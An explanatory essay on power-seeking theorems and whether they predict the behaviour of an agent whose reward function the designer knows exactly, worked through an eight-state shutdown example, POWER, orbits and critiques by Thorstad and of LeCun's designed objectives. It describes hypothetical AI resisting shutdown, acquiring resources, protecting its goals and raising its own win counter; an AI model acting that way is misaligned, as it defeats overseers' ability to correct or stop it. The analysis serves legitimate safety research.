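# What power-seeking theorems imply when the designer knows the exact reward function

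## Reward functions, optimal behaviour and the claim that power serves most goals

Power-seeking theorems describe agents that always take the course of action that scores highest under a fixed rule. They show that in many environments, under most scoring rules, the best course keeps the agent's options open and avoids shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the first formal theory of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to clarify a dispute between researchers who expected highly intelligent machines to gather resources and resist deactivation, and others who thought this fear projected human instincts onto software.

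In the claim that power serves most goals, "most" refers to a large set of possible reward functions. A designer who has written a reward function in code has only that one and can read it, so it is not obvious that a result about most reward functions has any bearing on the designer's own.

### An agent in eight states

The theorems use a standard model of decision making, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states and a set of actions, and the probability of moving to each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. A reward function gives a number to each state, and the agent receives that number at every time step it spends there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

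Turner and colleagues work through an example with eight states, small enough to check by hand. The agent begins at Start, where it can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. With plain labels in place of the paper's arrows, the possible moves are these:

| State | Where the agent can be one step later |
|---|---|
| Start | Shutdown, L0 or R0 |
| Shutdown | Shutdown |
| L0 (entry to the left room) | L1 or L2 |
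| L1 | L1 or L2 |
| L2 | L1 |
| R0 (entry to the right room) | R1 or R2 |
| R1 | R1 or R2 |
| R2 | R2 or R1 |

The two rooms are alike except that the agent can stay at R2 but not at L2. Every move in this graph has a fixed outcome, though MDPs in general allow random outcomes.

A terminal state is one the agent cannot leave, and Shutdown is the only one here. Researchers often use terminal states to represent an agent that has been switched off or destroyed. In this formalism, the agent keeps receiving the terminal state's reward at every later step, so Shutdown's value depends on the reward assigned to it and need not be zero.

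Comparing policies requires adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The discount rate, written γ, is a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies reward for each step of delay. The discounted value of a policy is the expected sum of the reward now, γ times the reward one step later, γ² times the reward after that, and so on. An optimal policy has the highest value for the given reward function and discount rate, and every finite MDP has at least one.

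Suppose a reward function gives 1 to L0, 0.3 to R1 and 0 to everything else. An agent that goes left collects 1 after one step and nothing afterwards, for a value of γ. An agent that goes right and stays at R1 collects 0.3 at every step from the second onwards, for a value of 0.3γ²/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5, going left is better, with a value of 0.5 against 0.15. At γ = 0.9, going right is better, with a value of 2.43 against 0.9. The optimal choice switches at a discount rate of about 0.77, even though the reward function stays the same.

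As γ approaches 1, rewards that the agent collects only once stop mattering, and only the long-run average reward per step counts. Going left in the example averages 0, and settling at R1 averages 0.3. If the only reward is 1 at R2, the agent can stay there and average 1, but if the only reward is 1 at L2, it has to step out to L1 every other turn and can average at most one half.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

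The informal argument is older than the theorems. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They include protecting the goal from modification, protecting the system itself and acquiring resources. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, applied the argument to his usual example, a robot whose goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess once someone has turned it off, so an action that lets this happen scores very low by the robot's own goal. The argument does not appeal to fear or a survival instinct, and he held that it works equally for neural networks and theorem provers. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that "very smart people" still disputed the logic.

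In MDP terms, Omohundro's robot has a reward function that is 0 at the terminal state and positive at every other state. With such a function, avoiding Shutdown is optimal in the eight-state graph at any discount rate above zero.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general claim its usual name and wording, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, as in "money is power", which overlaps with much of Bostrom's list.

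Bostrom attached conditions to each item. Self-preservation helps only an agent whose goal extends some way into the future. Acquiring resources helps only if the agent can get them easily and turn them into something useful, and rivals may already have taken them. But even a modest goal can give an agent a reason to use more resources. An agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, spend further resources on repeatedly checking the count, as long as it had nothing better to do and using the resources had no downside.

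Bostrom's wording moves from the claim that certain things would help agents reach their goals to the claim that agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that the second claim does not follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but that does not mean he would rob a bank, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. He adds that the argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

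The bank example is a fair objection to reasoning from one goal at a time. In an MDP, however, a single reward function has to include everything that counts in the agent's choice, including scruples, and the optimal policy is the best one after weighing all of it. If robbing the bank is optimal, then the scruples had too little weight in the reward function or were missing from it. Thorstad's gap between "useful" and "pursued" therefore depends on the numbers in the function, which a designer might reasonably expect to know.

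### Does a designed objective escape the worry?

Bostrom offered convergent reasons as a way to predict an agent's behaviour "without detailed knowledge" of its final goals. He also described prediction through design competence, which means expecting an agent to pursue a particular goal because its designers successfully gave it that goal. On this reading, convergence is meant for people without that knowledge, and the person who wrote the objective has a better way to predict what the agent will do.

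Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who teaches at New York University and chairs the company AMI Labs, is a prominent advocate of AI built around designed objectives. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) describes an architecture in which a world model predicts the outcomes of possible actions, a task objective scores those outcomes, and guardrail objectives add safety constraints. The system then searches for the actions that score best. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the alternative, acting without being able to predict the consequences, "might be dangerous". In earlier slides, LeCun (2024) gave the goal as systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

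This argument has considerable merit. Designers do not pick an objective at random from all possible ones, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Omohundro's definition of a drive also allows for explicit counteraction, which is what guardrail terms provide. If a constraint is missing, the designer can see where to add it.

Those who disagree reply that the worry comes from the goal itself, not from any uncertainty about what the goal is. The goal of Omohundro's chess robot is known. So is the goal of Bostrom's agent that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi, yet in many situations that agent would still have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. We can correctly predict that it will pursue its goal without knowing what the pursuit will involve. The argument also applies to LeCun's architecture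 because its costs are rewards with the sign reversed, as *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* makes explicit. According to *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the architecture may well lead to controllable AI, but only if someone first solves a hard technical problem centred on one module, the intrinsic cost.

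That module is the part of the design that a person writes and training does not alter. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes it as computing the agent's immediate "discomfort", which includes damage to the agent as well as violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. It is ordinary to want an expensive robot to avoid damage, but by writing this into the objective by hand, the designer gives the agent a reason to protect itself before any instrumental reasoning begins.

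Thorstad's scepticism about power-seeking offers limited reassurance to the designer of such a module, because it rests partly on the observation that language models understand instructions in context and refuse absurd readings of them. Thorstad finds it easy to see how things could go badly wrong when people have to formalise goals and hard-code them as simple instructions.

The reply to LeCun is right that making an objective readable does not change what maximises it, but it does not show that any particular designed objective rewards resistance to shutdown. The chess robot's reasoning holds because Shutdown has a lower reward than carrying on. If the designer gave Shutdown a high enough reward, the same reasoning would lead the agent to switch itself off.

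### Planning agents and trained agents

All this assumes that the agent uses the reward function when it acts. A planning agent does, because it searches for actions that maximise a reward written in its code. A trained agent's behaviour was shaped by a reward during training, but the agent may do no such search when it acts. LeCun's slides draw a similar line between systems that map a state straight to an action and systems that plan with a world model, and he places agents built on language models in the first group. The distinction is useful even if one doesn't share his low opinion of those agents. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes how people rate a language model's outputs and training then adjusts the model's parameters so that good outputs score higher. He says a "pure" language model does no search, though some systems now generate many candidate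 answers and use a separate network to pick the best. LeCun's own architecture also allows mixed designs, since a planner's chosen actions can serve as training examples for a network that later acts without planning. For a trained agent, the known reward is a fact about its training, and how well it predicts the agent's present behaviour is an empirical question.

### Three things "knowing the reward" can mean

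Even for a planning agent, the phrase "the designer knows the reward function" is ambiguous, and much of the disagreement over designed objectives stems from this ambiguity.

Knowing the exact reward function can mean being able to read its code, but a designer who can read the code may still misjudge which states score well. Suppose Omohundro's chess robot keeps a count of games won in a register, and its objective is to make that number as large as possible. The best-scoring states include ones in which the program has raised the count without playing any chess, so a designer who reads the objective as "win games" is mistaken. Learned components make it even harder to tell from the code which states score well. In one of the robot-planning systems that LeCun presents, the cost is the distance between a predicted state and a target state, and a neural network has learned how to represent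 both. The formula for the distance is short, but which arrangements of real objects count as close to the target depends on the network.

A designer may instead know the reward for every state. For the eight-state graph, this is a list of eight numbers. In chess, if the reward is 1 for a position in which the agent has won and 0 for any other, a competent player can give the reward for any position they are shown.

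Someone can have either kind of knowledge without knowing which behaviour maximises the reward. A chess player who can score every finished game still does not know the best first move. Even in the eight-state graph, with rewards of 1 at L0 and 0.3 at R1, the largest reward is on the left but a farsighted agent goes right. To work this out, one needs the table of moves and the discount rate as well as the rewards. The calculation is easy here because only eleven distinct routes lead out of Start: one into Shutdown, four through the left room and six through the right. It is harder in larger environments, and Turner and colleagues remark that it is "hard enough to compute an optimal policy for a single reward function".

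Suppose the objective includes a guardrail that subtracts 10 points if the agent blocks its off switch. The designer can read this term and say exactly which states trigger the penalty. But whether 10 points is enough depends on how much reward the agent could collect by staying on, and that amount isn't written in the reward code.

Power-seeking is a kind of behaviour, so whether a given reward function favours it depends on which behaviour is optimal for that function. The theorems describe optimal behaviour across large families of reward functions without solving for any one of them. Standard methods for solving an MDP compute the optimal behaviour for a single reward function from its values, the environment's transitions and the discount rate.

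## What the power-seeking theorems prove

The theorems compare what an agent can still do after one choice with what it can still do after another. In the eight-state graph, everything the agent can do in the left room has a counterpart in the right room, and the agent can do more in the right room. Swapping the rewards of matching states therefore turns any reward function that makes left the better choice into one that makes right the better choice. Most of the proofs by Turner and colleagues use a swap of this kind.

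### Options as visit distributions

The starting state and the policy determine how often the agent visits each state. Turner and colleagues record this in a visit distribution, which has one number per state. A visit at time t adds γᵗ to that state's number, or γᵗ times the probability of the visit if moves are random. An agent that starts at L1 and stays there has 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) at L1 and 0 everywhere else. If it alternates between L1 and L2, it has 1/(1 − γ²) at L1 and γ/(1 − γ²) at L2. The policy's value is the sum of each state's number times its reward.

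The reward function is used only in that last step, so the set of visit distributions available from a state s, written F(s), describes what the agent can do from s whatever the reward is. Each distribution in F(s) is one of the agent's options. Shutdown has one option and L1 has two. R1 has three, because the agent can stay there, alternate with R2, or move to R2 and stay.

An option is non-dominated if it is the single best one for at least one reward function and discount rate. Alternating between R1 and R2 is never the single best option, because the agent should stay at R1 if R1 has the higher reward, and move to R2 and stay there if R2 does. Alternating between L1 and L2 can be the single best option, because the agent can't stay at L2.

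### The POWER formula

POWER is Turner and colleagues' measure of how much power a state gives the agent. For one reward function R, the optimal value V(s, γ) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s, so it measures how well the agent can do by R. Averaging it over a probability distribution of reward functions covers a range of goals. POWER is this average with two corrections:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

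E is the average over the distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a discounted sum, which can grow without limit as γ approaches 1, into a weighted average of the reward per step from the next step onwards.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. At Shutdown the agent gets the same reward at every later step, so POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. At R1 the agent can spend every later step at whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward, so POWER is the average of the larger of two draws, 2/3. At L1 the agent can visit L2 only every other step, so POWER falls in between, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

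An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with at least as much POWER on average. R0 and R1 have equal POWER, as do L0 and L1. So at Start, going right seeks the most POWER and shutting down seeks the least.

Moves that a farsighted agent can quickly undo have little effect on its POWER. When two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between b and c, their POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ), which approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. Large differences come from moves that are slow or impossible to reverse, such as entering Shutdown.

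These figures depend on the distribution. If the distribution puts all its weight on the reward function that gives 1 to Shutdown and 0 to everything else, Shutdown has a POWER of 1 and R1 has a POWER of 0. A general claim that Shutdown offers little power therefore has to cover a range of distributions, which is why the theorems are stated for "most" of them.

### What "most" means

A permutation of a reward function keeps the same rewards but changes which state gets each one. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that its permutations can produce. If the eight states all have different rewards, the orbit has 40,320 members.

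For two quantities f and g that depend on the reward function, Turner and colleagues write f ≥most g when, in every orbit, at least as many members make f larger than g as make g larger than f. They compare two actions using P(s, a, γ), the probability that an optimal policy takes action a at state s. For a single known reward function, this probability is 1 or 0. The definition of ≥most also covers distributions over reward functions, whose orbits come from permuting the states in the same way.

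This definition is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most". For example, the reward function that gives 1 to one state and 0 to the rest has an orbit of eight members, one for each state that could get the 1. At any discount rate between 0 and 1, right beats left when the 1 is at R0, R1 or R2, left beats right when it is at L0, L1 or L2, and they tie when it is at Start or Shutdown. The count is three against three, which satisfies the definition.

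With a penalty of −1 in place of the 1, the result is no longer even. Right is better in two cases, when the penalty is at L0 or L1, because the agent can't avoid those states if it goes left. Left is better only when the penalty is at R0. The other five cases are ties.

In another respect the definition is strict, because its condition must hold in every orbit. No choice of eight numbers produces an orbit in which left wins. But the count weights every member of an orbit equally, and Turner and colleagues note that people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

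If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Its orbit then has only one member, so a claim about most of the orbit applies to that distribution itself. With uniform draws, going right is therefore more likely to be optimal than going left at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, when only the next state's reward counts, the two are equally likely to be optimal.

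### When one set of options contains a copy of another

The permutation φ swaps L0 with R0, L1 with R1 and L2 with R2. Applying φ to the two options at L1 gives "stay at R1" and "alternate between R1 and R2", which are both available at R1. In general, a set of options B contains a copy of a set A if some permutation maps every option in A to an option in B. The permutation must consist of swaps, so that applying it twice restores the original.

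Proposition 6.6 uses this to compare states. If F(s) contains a copy of the non-dominated options at s′, then

POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ)

for every γ from 0 to 1 and every distribution with bounded rewards. If s also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse relation fails for γ strictly between 0 and 1, which means that s wins outright in at least one orbit. R1 meets both conditions when compared with L1, since the agent can move from R1 to R2 and stay. R1 and L1 both have more POWER than Shutdown in the same sense. These comparisons hold pair by pair. The orbit members that put Shutdown below L1 need not be the ones that put L1 below R1.

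Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, at the same state s. It assumes that the options that begin with a contain a copy of the options that begin with a′, and it has two conclusions, each with a condition of its own:

- If the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, then a tends to seek more POWER: the average POWER of the states that follow a is ≥most the average for a′.
- If the agent at s can reach the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions (or an action with identical effects), then a tends to be optimal: P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ).

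Both relations hold for every γ from 0 to 1. If action a also allows an option that is non-dominated at s and lies outside the copy, neither relation holds in reverse for γ strictly between 0 and 1.

All the conditions hold at Start, with right as a and left as a′. The agent can't return to Start, and the remaining action leads only to Shutdown. Turner and colleagues also suggest applying the proposition to a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would strictly reduce the robot's options, so optimal policies should tend not to do it.

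The proof for the two rooms works by swapping the rewards of matching states. Suppose that under some reward function the best plan through the left room is worth v and the best plan through the right room is worth a smaller amount, w. After the swap, the copy of the best left-hand plan is worth v, so the right room is worth at least v. Each left-hand plan is now worth what its copy on the right was worth before, which was at most w. Right is therefore better than left. Shutdown keeps its reward, so if left was the best of the three actions before the swap, right is the best after it. The condition about other routes ensures that the swap doesn't also improve some third action.

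The new reward function is in the same orbit as the old one, because it has the same numbers in different places. Two different reward functions also remain different after the swap, since repeating the swap restores each of them. So each member of the orbit that favours left has its own partner that favours right, and at least as many members favour right as favour left. In some orbits, strictly more do. For example, a reward function that gives 1 to both L2 and R2 favours right, where the agent can collect 1 at every step instead of every other step. The swap leaves this function unchanged, so it is not the partner of any function that favours left.

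### Shutdown and the long run

Proposition 6.9 does not settle whether the agent should enter a room or shut down, because neither room contains an exact copy of the shutdown option. The agent reaches Shutdown in one step and remains there, but needs two steps to reach any state in a room where it can stay. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that such exact matches are hard to find. They avoid this problem by considering only where the agent spends its time in the long run, which is all that matters at γ = 1.

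A recurrent state distribution gives the fraction of time the agent spends in each state over an unlimited future. Six are available from Start. The agent can spend all its time at Shutdown, L1, R1 or R2, or it can split its time equally between L1 and L2 or between R1 and R2. A policy is average-optimal if it achieves the highest long-run average reward.

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run outcomes, X and Y, that are available from the same state. Suppose that X contains a copy of Y, and that the outcomes in X and Y share no states with any other non-dominated outcome. Then

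P(X, average) ≥most P(Y, average)

where P(X, average) is the probability that some outcome in X is average-optimal. The reverse fails if X includes a non-dominated outcome outside the copy. How long the agent takes to reach an outcome no longer matters, so the theorem applies to many more environments than Proposition 6.9 does. It fits the regular layouts common in simulated environments, where several similar rooms, for instance, give several similar sets of long-run outcomes.

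Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state x where the agent can stay forever. If there is at least one other such state that the agent can reach, then

P(all long-run outcomes except staying at x, average) ≥most P(staying at x, average)

and with a third such state the reverse fails. The proof swaps the reward of x with the reward of one of the others. If x was strictly the best place to stay, the other state is now better than x.

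The corollary applies equally to shutdown, to R2, and to a robot idling at one particular spot in the middle of a room. Average-optimal robots tend not to remain at that spot, though they may well pass through it. An agent that enters shutdown has to remain there, so tending not to end up in shutdown means tending not to enter it at all. This is the formal result behind the statement that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

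Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to the video game Pac-Man. They treat "game over" as a terminal state that displays the final position, and they consider a moment when moving left means running into a ghost, which ends the game. Moving left leads only to that terminal state, while the other directions lead to thousands of long-run outcomes. The corollary then implies that average-optimal policies tend not to go left.

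The application keeps the game's movement rules but drops its score. Its reward functions assign arbitrary numbers to positions, and most of them look nothing like the real score. The result depends on how many places a living player can end up, not on the player's ability to keep collecting points.

### Why more POWER is not always better

POWER averages the optimal values of many reward functions, but this does not guarantee that optimal policies tend to seek it. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample with uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 1 (the limit as the discount rate approaches 1). An agent chooses between going north, to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east, to a state with a POWER of 2/3. Going north seeks more POWER but is optimal with probability only 1/3.

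A small graph shows how this can happen. The agent can go north to N or north-east to E. From N it can stay or continue to E, and from E it must move to one of two terminal states. An agent at N therefore has three places where it can end up, and the largest of three uniform draws averages 3/4. An agent at E has only two, which gives 2/3, so N has more POWER. But N has the highest reward of the three for only a third of reward functions. For the other two-thirds, the agent does best by going to a terminal state, and passing through N delays it, even though every outcome available from E is also available from N.

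Turner and colleagues explain the gap by comparing POWER to a mean and the probability of being optimal to a median. POWER depends on how much the agent gains under each reward function, while an action's probability of being optimal depends only on which reward functions make it best. This is why Proposition 6.9 needs a separate condition for each of its conclusions. The two measures agree at a fork where each action leads to a separate set of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. Such forks seem reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

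### From half of each orbit to three-quarters

The original theorems guarantee that at least half of each orbit agrees with the stated tendency, counting ties as agreement. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proved that more matching permutations guarantee a larger share, answering a question Turner and colleagues had raised. If the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, then in every orbit at least n times as many members favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Again counting ties as agreement, at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit agrees with the tendency.

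In the eight-state graph, the agent can stay at L1, R1 or R2 as well as at Shutdown, so n = 3. Avoiding Shutdown is therefore average-optimal for at least three-quarters of every orbit. If the eight rewards all differ, Shutdown has the highest reward of those four states in exactly a quarter of the permutations, and shutting down can't be average-optimal in the rest. It is often average-optimal in less than a quarter, because alternating between L1 and L2 sometimes gives a higher average reward than staying in any one state. If the rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the probability that shutting down is average-optimal is about 23.5%.

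The bound becomes more lopsided as the number of alternatives grows. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it average-optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's 2022 doctoral thesis, combines the two sets of results and extends the reasoning to money and time. More end states should be reachable with $1,000,000 and two years than with $1,000 and two months, so Turner speculates that optimal policies tend to seek nearly all available resources. This extension is informal. The theorem requires the larger set of end states to contain copies of the smaller one, not just to have more members, and nobody has a state graph of the real economy in which to check this.

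### Decision rules other than maximising

Turner and Tadepalli also showed that the argument does not depend on the agent being optimal. They treat a decision procedure as a rule that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and returns the probabilities of choosing an outcome from set A and from set B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some permutation turns every setting that makes A more likely into one that makes B more likely. If n permutations do this, and the settings they produce are all distinct and within the range under consideration, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings make B more likely as make A more likely. The proof counts settings as before, but matches each setting that makes A more likely with n partners instead of one.

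They illustrate this with a simplified game in which Pac-Man can end by being caught by the ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. The table shows how many of the six assignments make a fruit ending more likely than being caught, and how many do the reverse.

| Decision rule | Fruit more likely | Ghost more likely | Equal |
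|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random, with exponentially higher odds for higher utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random among endings with utility of at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Choose at random, ignoring utility | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose the ghost | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Every rule except the last is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, under the same conditions about copies, every rule that depends only on the available options' expected utilities has the tendency. They also apply the criterion to training procedures, treating the reward function as the setting and the trained policy as the result.

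An agent that picks the worst ending avoids the ghost as often as one that picks the best, because two endings have fruit and only one has the ghost. The result therefore depends little on good judgement or ambition. However, the procedure must be able to bring about the ending it selects. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

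The direction of the tendency also depends on whether rewards attach to actions or to later states. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player starts at the top of a ladder and can climb down, go left, go right, jump or press up. If the agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many settings in each orbit favour one of the other four actions as favour climbing down. But if the agent will die unless it climbs down, and rewards attach to the states it can reach later, most reward functions make climbing down optimal. The two results don't conflict, because they concern different families of reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less concerning and less useful in practice than retargetability over final outcomes.

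### Limits of the theorems

Turner and colleagues prove their results for finite MDPs in which the agent always knows the current state, but they note that most real tasks are only partially observable. Irregular randomness in the environment also limits where the results apply, because it can prevent an exact match between two nearly identical sets of outcomes. They left such "almost similar" sets to future work.

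The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise average reward. POWER changes continuously with the discount rate γ, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues did not prove the corresponding claim about which actions are optimal at those rates. They also say it is not yet formally understood whether, or when, an agent that seeks POWER takes power from others.

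The 2021 theorems cover only optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli's generalisation does not require optimality, and its central theorem does not assume a finite environment, but they do not see how to apply it to partially observable environments with infinitely many states. They conjecture that a procedure that gradually approaches a retargetable rule will show the same tendency after a finite time, which would cover many planning algorithms that stop before reaching the optimum.

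## What follows for one reward function that is fully known

Turner and colleagues state that their key results apply to individual reward functions as well as to probability distributions over them. They start with an observer who is unsure what an agent will maximise, perhaps because some detail of the reward is unsettled or the agent does not exist yet, but they add that the results do not depend on this uncertainty. The theorems also cover degenerate distributions, which put all their weight on one reward function, as when the observer knows exactly what the agent will maximise.

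For one known reward function, the theorems establish a fact about its orbit. Nearly all the members of that orbit are functions the designer did not write, so the theorems don't predict what an agent with the designer's own function will do.

### Applying the shutdown result to a single function

A degenerate distribution puts all its probability on one reward function R, and its orbit contains one such distribution for each distinct permutation of R. Under each of these distributions, avoiding Shutdown is average-optimal with probability 1 or 0, so the shutdown result reduces to a count of permutations. At least as many of them make avoiding Shutdown the only average-optimal choice as make entering it the only one. This count does not determine which choice is average-optimal for R itself.

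The extension to single functions still matters because it answers the objection that the tendency comes from assuming ignorance, for example from drawing every state's reward from the same distribution. The result holds in every orbit, so there is no set of eight reward values for which most placements in the eight-state graph favour shutdown.

Only a reward function that gives every state the same reward has an orbit with a single member, because permuting its rewards changes nothing. The theorem applies to that function itself, but every policy is optimal for it, so the designer learns nothing of interest.

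A larger majority doesn't settle what is optimal for one known reward function either. With n copies of the smaller set of outcomes, the guaranteed share of the orbit is n/(n + 1), which is always below 1. Suppose a game lasts up to a million steps, the agent can quit at any step, and a reward function gives 1 for quitting at one particular step and 0 otherwise. There are a million such functions. When the agent reaches step 436, carrying on is optimal under 999,564 of them, quitting is optimal under one, and the choice makes no difference under the other 435 because their steps have passed. A designer who wants the agent to stop at step 436 can write the function that rewards quitting there, and an optimal agent will then do so.

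### One reward function and its 1,680 arrangements

Thorstad illustrates the same point with a reward function for the eight-state graph, the theorems' own example. It assigns 3 to Shutdown, 2 to L1 and L2, 1 to R1 and R2, and 0 to Start, L0 and R0. The long-run average reward is 3 for shutting down, 2 for going to the left room and 1 for going to the right room, so shutting down is average-optimal. Shutting down is also optimal at every discount rate above 0, because from the next step onwards the agent receives the highest reward in the graph.

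Since some of the eight numbers repeat, they have 8!/(2! × 2! × 3!) = 1,680 distinct arrangements. The average-optimal choice for each arrangement depends on how the reward at Shutdown compares with the best average available elsewhere, which is the largest of four numbers: the reward at L1, the reward at R1, the reward at R2, and the mean of L1 and L2. Making this comparison for all 1,680 arrangements gives the following counts.

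| Reward at Shutdown | Shutting down strictly best | Avoiding it strictly best | Tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 210 | 0 | 0 | 210 |
| 2 | 108 | 190 | 122 | 420 |
| 1 | 3 | 390 | 27 | 420 |
| 0 | 0 | 630 | 0 | 630 |
| Any | 321 | 1,210 | 149 | 1,680 |

Avoiding shutdown is better in 1,210 arrangements and shutting down is better in 321, which exceeds the three-to-one ratio that Turner and Tadepalli's version of the theorem guarantees for this graph. The known reward function, Thorstad's, is one of the 321. It is also in the minority if we ignore Shutdown and compare only the two rooms, because the left room is better for it, while the right room has the higher average in 894 arrangements and the left room in 586, with 200 ties.

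Someone who knew only the eight numbers, and thought every arrangement equally likely, would give shutting down about a 19% chance of being strictly best. That figure reflects their uncertainty about the arrangement. Once they learned that the 3 belongs to Shutdown, they would raise it to 100%, wherever the other numbers go.

### POWER when there is only one goal

A degenerate distribution also changes what POWER measures. POWER is an average over reward functions, and with only one function R there is nothing to average:

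POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

When the distribution contains only R, a state's POWER is R's optimal value from the next step onwards, rescaled to a reward per step. For Thorstad's function, it equals 3 at Start and Shutdown, 2 at every state in the left room and 1 at every state in the right room, whatever the discount rate. Turner and colleagues prove that no state's POWER can exceed the highest reward in the environment, averaged over the distribution. For a single function, that limit is its highest reward, which is 3 here, so Shutdown has as much POWER as any state could have.

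With uniformly distributed rewards, Shutdown had the least POWER in the graph, 1/2, and R1 had 2/3. Thorstad's function reverses the order, so by the formal definition an agent at Start seeks the most POWER by switching itself off. Thorstad (2024) makes the general point in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that an agent that ranks shutdown highest can seek power by shutting down, which the theorems don't rule out.

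Even for a single function, seeking POWER and acting optimally can come apart. Rearranging the formula gives

V(s, γ) = R(s) + γ/(1 − γ) × POWER(s, γ)

so POWER leaves out the reward at the state the agent moves into. Take the earlier function with 1 at L0 and 0.3 at R1, at γ = 0.5. L0 has a POWER of 0, because nothing in the left room pays after the first visit, and R0 has a POWER of 0.3. Going right therefore seeks more POWER, although going left is optimal. The difference matters less as γ approaches 1.

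When the reward function is known, POWER measures only how well the agent can achieve that one goal. A designer who hears that the agent "seeks POWER" therefore learns almost nothing except that it pursues its future reward.

### Why the count adds nothing once the optimum is known

The argument that the theorem cannot inform a designer who has solved the problem has three premises and a conclusion:

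1. Applied to a known reward function R, the theorem compares numbers of permutations of R.
2. The agent maximises R, and not any other permutation of it.
3. R, the environment's dynamics and the discount rate together fix which actions are optimal.
4. Someone who has worked out the optimal actions therefore learns nothing more from the count about what the agent will do.

The definition of ≥most makes the theorem a claim about permutations, which nobody in the debate denies. The disagreement is over what such a claim could imply about an agent. In the 2024 paper, Thorstad considers an agent that has fixed beliefs about its reward and maximises expected reward given those beliefs. If the agent thinks some permuted function might be the right one, its beliefs already include that possibility. The number of permutations on each side gives it no further reason to act, so Thorstad calls the count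 "behaviorally irrelevant". The 2026 paper uses a similar phrase, "motivationally inert", for the case of the function with 3 at Shutdown. An agent with those values acts on them and isn't influenced by how it would act on rearranged values.

The premise that the agent maximises a single function also covers an agent that is uncertain between several reward functions and cannot learn more about which is right. A policy's expected value is then its visit distribution multiplied, state by state, by the average of those functions, so the agent behaves exactly as if it were maximising that average. The premise does assume that the agent plans and that its search works. If the agent follows another known rule, such as choosing at random with higher odds for better outcomes, the argument still holds with a small change, because R and the rule together fix the probability of each action. Turner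 and Tadepalli's generalisation to such rules also relies on counting permutations.

The agent maximises the reward function its code computes, which may differ from the one the designer has in mind. Suppose the designer of Thorstad's function intends Shutdown to give a reward of 3 at every step, but the program stops giving rewards once the agent has shut down. Shutting down is then worth 3γ, and staying at L1 is worth 2γ²/(1 − γ), which is more for any γ above 0.6. A farsighted agent therefore avoids shutdown, even though the code still assigns it a reward of 3.

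The premise that the three ingredients fix the optimal actions is true by definition, provided that all three are right. The same reward function can have different optimal actions if the discount rate or the available moves change. Suppose the reward is 2 at Shutdown, 3 at L2, 1 at L1 and 0 elsewhere. Under average reward, shutting down ties with going left, since the agent can't stay at L2 and averages 2 by alternating between L1 and L2. At any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, shutting down is better because its reward starts sooner. But if the designer has overlooked a move that lets the agent stay at L2, going left is better for any γ above 2/3.

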